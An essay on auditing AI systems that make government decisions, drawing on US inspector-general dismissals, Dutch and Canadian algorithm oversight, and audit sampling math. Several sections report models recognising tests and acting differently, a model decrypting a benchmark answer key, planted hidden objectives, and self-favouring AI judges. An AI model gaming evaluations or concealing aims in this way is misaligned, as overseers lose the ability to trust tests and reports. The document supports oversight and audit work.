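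On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two of the cabinet departments that had one, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* adds that the heads of the agencies the inspectors had been investigating then enforced the dismissals by cutting off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

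Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 the federal judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had violated the law but refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days in the job "is not irreparable harm". Had she reinstated them, the president could have given the required notice and dismissed them again a month later. She postponed their other claims until the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the Federal Trade Commission. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection against dismissal, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The inspectors' case then resumed. The law they rely on may still survive because it only requires notice and an explanation, which limits a president less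 than a list of permitted grounds would.

Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reports nearly 20 dismissals by June 2026 and notes that in 2025 the administration also held back funding for the council that coordinates the inspectors.

The case suggests that a notice period is weak protection if an overseer loses access on the first day and a court takes eight months to rule. In an automated agency, a month without an inspector is long enough to replace the model and to change its instructions and then restore them. A law could instead delay any dismissal, and preserve the inspector's access, until parliament or a court confirms the dismissal.

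There is some force in the argument for the president's power, which is that voters elect him to run the executive and somebody has to be able to remove a bad inspector. Newhouse's article is about flaws that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in how the inspectors themselves are overseen. Having parliament appoint the overseer of a governing AI system would meet much of this argument, because the overseer would be outside the executive but still answer to elected representatives.

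### How many cases to check

Suppose 1 percent of the system's decisions break the rule. The chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains none of them is 0.99^*n*, the same calculation that gives the size of a test bank. Auditors who want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one need

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 cases. The number hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes, so 299 cases are enough for a day's work or a year's. At an hour each, two auditors could examine them in about a month.

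A sample with no violations is fairly likely even if the system gets half a percent of cases wrong, which at 20,000 decisions a day means 100 people a day. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they notice only half, they need to check 598 cases.

To find errors that fall on a small group, auditors need a different sample. Suppose 2 percent of claimants are paid every four weeks and the system gets a fifth of their cases wrong. Those errors affect only 0.4 percent of all cases, so a random sample of 299 has a 30 percent chance of missing them all. If the auditors sample only these claimants, 14 cases give them a 95 percent chance of finding the problem. But they have to suspect that group first, which is a good reason to talk to advice centres.

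All of this fails if the system or the agency chooses the cases. A system that picks 299 correct decisions for the auditors will pass however many others it got wrong, and an agency that learns in advance which files the auditors want can alter them. The agency should therefore commit to a fixed set of records before the auditors choose cases, for instance by publishing the latest root of an append-only log. The auditors then draw entry numbers at random, perhaps with dice in public, and the agency has to produce those entries. If it can't find a file, the auditors should count that case as a failure, because otherwise files that show errors will tend to go missing.

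### Models that recognise a test

Drawing on past decisions also protects against a system that behaves well only while it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars.

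Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

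There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. Its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, the model remarked more often in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

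In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts prepares for governments, concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. In March Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find obscure facts on the web. In two cases the model failed to find the answer, began to suspect that the question came from a test, worked out which test it was, and located and decrypted the answer key. None of these experiments involved government decisions, and nobody has shown that a model deciding benefit claims would treat test cases differently from real ones. But an auditor who relied only on test cases could not rule this out.

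Some behaviour never appears in ordinary records. Past decisions about income will not show how the system reacts to an order to suspend it, or to a minister's instruction to cut off opponents' benefits. To check for such behaviour, auditors have to run realistic tests. They could put invented claimants into the live queue, based on real cases with a few facts changed, and have the treasury cancel the payments afterwards. The invented wages would have to appear in the employers' and tax records that the system consults. The test works only if very few people know about it, and the system should not be able to read their messages.

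### Searching for a hidden aim

For Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective that was meant to be hard to find. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in the programs that score models' answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it did not belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from these programs. The four teams had three days to discover this aim. The three that succeeded all had access to the model's parameters and training data. They found useful evidence by searching the data, and some also traced which concepts were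 active inside the model as it wrote.

Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent.

In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments called AuditBench. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that it would not admit to when asked. Their AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways, and tools for looking inside the model helped less. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the human teams also had the training data and may have been better at using what they saw. But it does mean that access to a model's parameters achieves little unless the auditor has methods that work on them.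 How easily the investigator found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it.

In all of these experiments, someone had planted the aim and knew what it was. An audit office examining a ruling system would not know whether the system had a hidden aim at all. Finding nothing in a three-day search would be fairly weak evidence that it had none.

### Nine Dutch algorithms, and a swapped formula

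Most failures that public auditors have found are much more mundane. The Netherlands Court of Audit began by writing a framework for auditing algorithms, since the government had none. It covers five areas: data, privacy, ethics, computer security and who is responsible for the algorithm. The programs the Court examined were fairly simple. Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) notes that they were not black boxes, and that quality control matters more as algorithms learn with less input from officials.

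The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) examined nine algorithms in use. The three that passed decided whether people were medically fit to drive, matched traffic fines to number plates, and checked benefit payments. The police failed because they did not check for bias in a program that forecast where crime would happen. The office for identity data could not verify for itself that a program it had bought judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which in an AI-run government would mean that nobody knew who could change the rules.

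The responsible minister promised action at once. The Court called the reaction of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed unwilling to do what she had promised. It could only urge their minister to ask them again. The Court also warned against switching algorithms off without thought. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

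The Netherlands Court of Audit later counted 433 AI systems and asked agencies about their own checks. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems and had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. The Court has continued to examine individual programs since then. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), published under its Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, it asked for improvements to the algorithm that customs uses to check exports.

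The most serious recent finding came from a different body, the Dutch justice ministry's inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). In February 2026 it published its first investigation of algorithms, which covered those the probation services use to advise judges and prisons on how likely a person is to reoffend. One of them, OxRec, had separate formulas for suspects and convicted people, and the two had been swapped. The service began using OxRec in 2018, according to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange in parliament. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) adds that the program handled drug use badly, ignored serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

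The service used the program in about 44,000 cases a year. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) estimates that the swap caused risk to be wrongly assessed in about a quarter of the recommendations, while DutchNews.nl gives an error rate of 20 percent. The program mostly underestimated how dangerous people were. The service's director could not rule out that somebody had left prison too early or received a longer sentence because of it, but thought this very unlikely. The service has stopped using the program.

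A simple check would probably have found this fault. If a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, anyone who recalculated 11 random cases with the right formulas would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. Researchers had warned the ministry about OxRec in 2020, but they were questioning whether its design was fair, because its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. Their warning did not cover the fact that the installed program was not following the design.

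### Canada's directive

Canada tries to match the amount of oversight to the harm a system could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new federal systems since April 2020, requires a department to fill in a questionnaire before using such a system. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, for decisions with little impact that officials can easily reverse, to level IV, for very serious ones that they cannot.

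The duties increase with the level. From level II up, someone other than the developers must review the system, and since 2023 the department has had to publish that review or a summary of it before launch. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge the result.

The department answers the questionnaire itself, though, and the scoring leaves some room for manoeuvre. The boundaries between levels are at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the maximum score. If a department has enough safeguards in place, it may deduct 15 percent from its score. A benefit system that scored 58 percent would then come out at

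58 × 0.85 = 49.3

which moves it from level III to level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible in general, but here it can remove the most important one. The department also chooses its own reviewer, who may be a university researcher or a company under contract to it.

Evidence on compliance is patchy. In April 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried out. At about that time, the federal government's website listed only 18 impact assessments. Most of the gap may be lawful, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, and it exempts older systems. But departments decide whether the directive applies to them, so outsiders can't tell how many more assessments there should be. The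 directive is also an internal policy rather than a statute, which makes it harder for a claimant to rely on in court.

### AI as auditor

An audit office that checks 299 cases leaves millions unread, but an AI auditor could read every decision on the day the system made it. The UAE's minister for AI has said that AI systems already help audit the government's agents.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for guidance because it has long dealt with a similar problem. Legislatures give power to agencies that know more about their subject than legislators or judges do and that may come to pursue their own aims. Caputo mostly considers AI systems that help govern other AI, for example by proposing the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly. An accountable person might then accept or reject the proposal.

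Caputo's first suggestion is to delegate only for a limited purpose. American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Congress has to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. An AI auditor told to check whether the benefit system is fair would have to decide what fairness is. It could avoid that decision if it were told instead to list every claimant who lost a payment despite having an average monthly income below 1,500. Caputo would also keep AI from making some decisions at all. For an audit office, these should include what to investigate and when an investigation is over.

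Caputo also draws on how courts review decisions they lack the expertise to judge. Courts ask whether the agency gave its true reasons, considered the whole record and listened to the people affected, and an AI system could have the same duties. He hopes that techniques for inspecting models will eventually reveal more about why an AI system acted than anyone can learn about an official. That may happen, but at present a model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced it. An AI auditor can avoid this problem better than most systems because it can point to particular cases. If it flags a claimant whose January wage came early, a person can check the payroll record and see within minutes whether the flag is right. Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary, and it offers no test for when a delegation is safe.

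Cases that the AI auditor wrongly passes are the greater danger, since nobody has a reason to open them. People should therefore draw their own random sample from the cases it has cleared. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* describes a similar problem with AI-drafted regulations. Reviewers also have to look for evidence that the AI left out, which she expects to take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and Skerry writes for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking. But omissions are a real difficulty, in an AI system's audit reports as much as in regulations.

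There is also evidence that models favour their own work and that of similar models. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to score their own summaries above those of other models and of people, and that the preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own work. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models acting as judges favoured other models that made similar mistakes. An older, weaker model from another developer might therefore make a better auditor than the newest one. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used GPT-3.5 to screen code written by the stronger GPT-4 and pass the most suspicious pieces to people. This worked better than having people check pieces at random, though a monitor much weaker than the system it watches will miss faults it cannot understand.

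### Separate systems for drafting, interpreting and enforcing

The objection to letting an AI system audit itself may also apply to letting one system draft, interpret and enforce rules. Montesquieu's argument for separating powers applies partly to machines. A system that interprets guidance it has written can fill any gap from its own notes, so nobody finds out that the text has gaps. A separate interpreter that receives only the published text might disagree with the drafting system about whether the early wage counts in December or January, which would show that the text does not settle the matter. Officials could run this test before they issue the guidance.

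The protection depends on how differently the systems fail. Suppose each of the three makes a particular kind of mistake in 5 percent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three make it in the same case with a probability of

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 cases. Suppose instead that whenever one system makes the mistake, there is a one in two chance that the next one repeats it. The probability becomes

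0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or once in 80. The numbers are invented, but Elliot Kim's comparison of 350 models gives a reason to expect overlap, and buying three products that all run on the same supplier's model would make it worse.

Three systems also don't provide much separation if one administrator writes the instructions for all of them. Different agencies should hold the keys, and the systems should share no memory and communicate only through published texts and logged decisions. This would make government slower and more expensive, and some disagreements between the systems would be noise that people have to sort out. Separation would still be worthwhile for enforcement, because a treasury with a simple program and its own conditions can block a payment change without interpreting the whole statute. Separating the drafter from the interpreter brings less benefit unless people read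 the disagreements and correct the text.

### Checking the law before each action

Audits examine actions after they happen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that would check an AI agent's authority before each of its acts took effect. An independent registry would list every agent and the identified person or organisation legally responsible for it. Cryptography would attach to each agent a set of *smart legal instruments*, legal documents that a computer can evaluate. The system would compare each act with these documents and with the legislation and court rulings in force at that moment. Withdrawing an agent's registration would end its authority to act.

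In the benefit scheme, this could let an oversight body know which agents exist and who is responsible for each, and give it a record of the authority behind every stopped payment. Oversight bodies usually struggle to get this information. Blycha and colleagues also recognise that controls are not enough if the organisation running an agent writes them alone.

The proposal is weaker on the interpretation of law. As with rules as code, somebody has to choose how the computer treats the early wage, and if they choose wrongly, every wrongful stop will pass the check. Using a language model for the evaluation would bring back the problem of interpretations that change when the model is updated. The registry would also be very powerful because it could switch off all of an agency's agents, and a government that controlled it could just as easily use it against the agents of independent auditors.

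Blycha and colleagues claim that any legal or economic system that includes autonomous machines must first have such infrastructure, and that economic instability is likely without it. This seems too strong, since they list empirical testing and the governance of the registry among the design's open questions. The registry of responsible persons is the more convincing half of the design, and a government could adopt it without the rest.

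### Audits for show

An agency can pass its audits without changing how it makes decisions. The British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become rituals that check whether an organisation has control procedures, but seldom whether its work is any good. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist Broughel expects AI to make this worse. He is replying to an essay by Caputo, which suggested that AI could make bureaucracy easier to examine. Broughel objects that this assumes the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. If officials' incentives stay the same, he argues, AI will help them produce more impressive justifications for decisions they have already made, which he calls "scrutability theater".

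Broughel's example is public comment on proposed regulations. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so an agency could infer that the sender probably knew something and had something at stake. In 2017, before language models could write comments, nearly 18 million of the 22 million submitted on a plan to repeal internet rules were fake. Now anyone can produce expert-sounding comments with almost no effort, and an agency may start to discount them all while still reporting how many it received. Comments still influence rules, or did until recently. Broughel cites a government survey in which nearly all of 52 federal offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their rules.

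Caputo, in a note published with Broughel's essay, agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies directly. This is a good answer where the records are available. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, even a very capable model would have found no trace of ChatGPT in the government's first file. Justin Fox's question became known because a judge had the power to order the government to hand over the rest.
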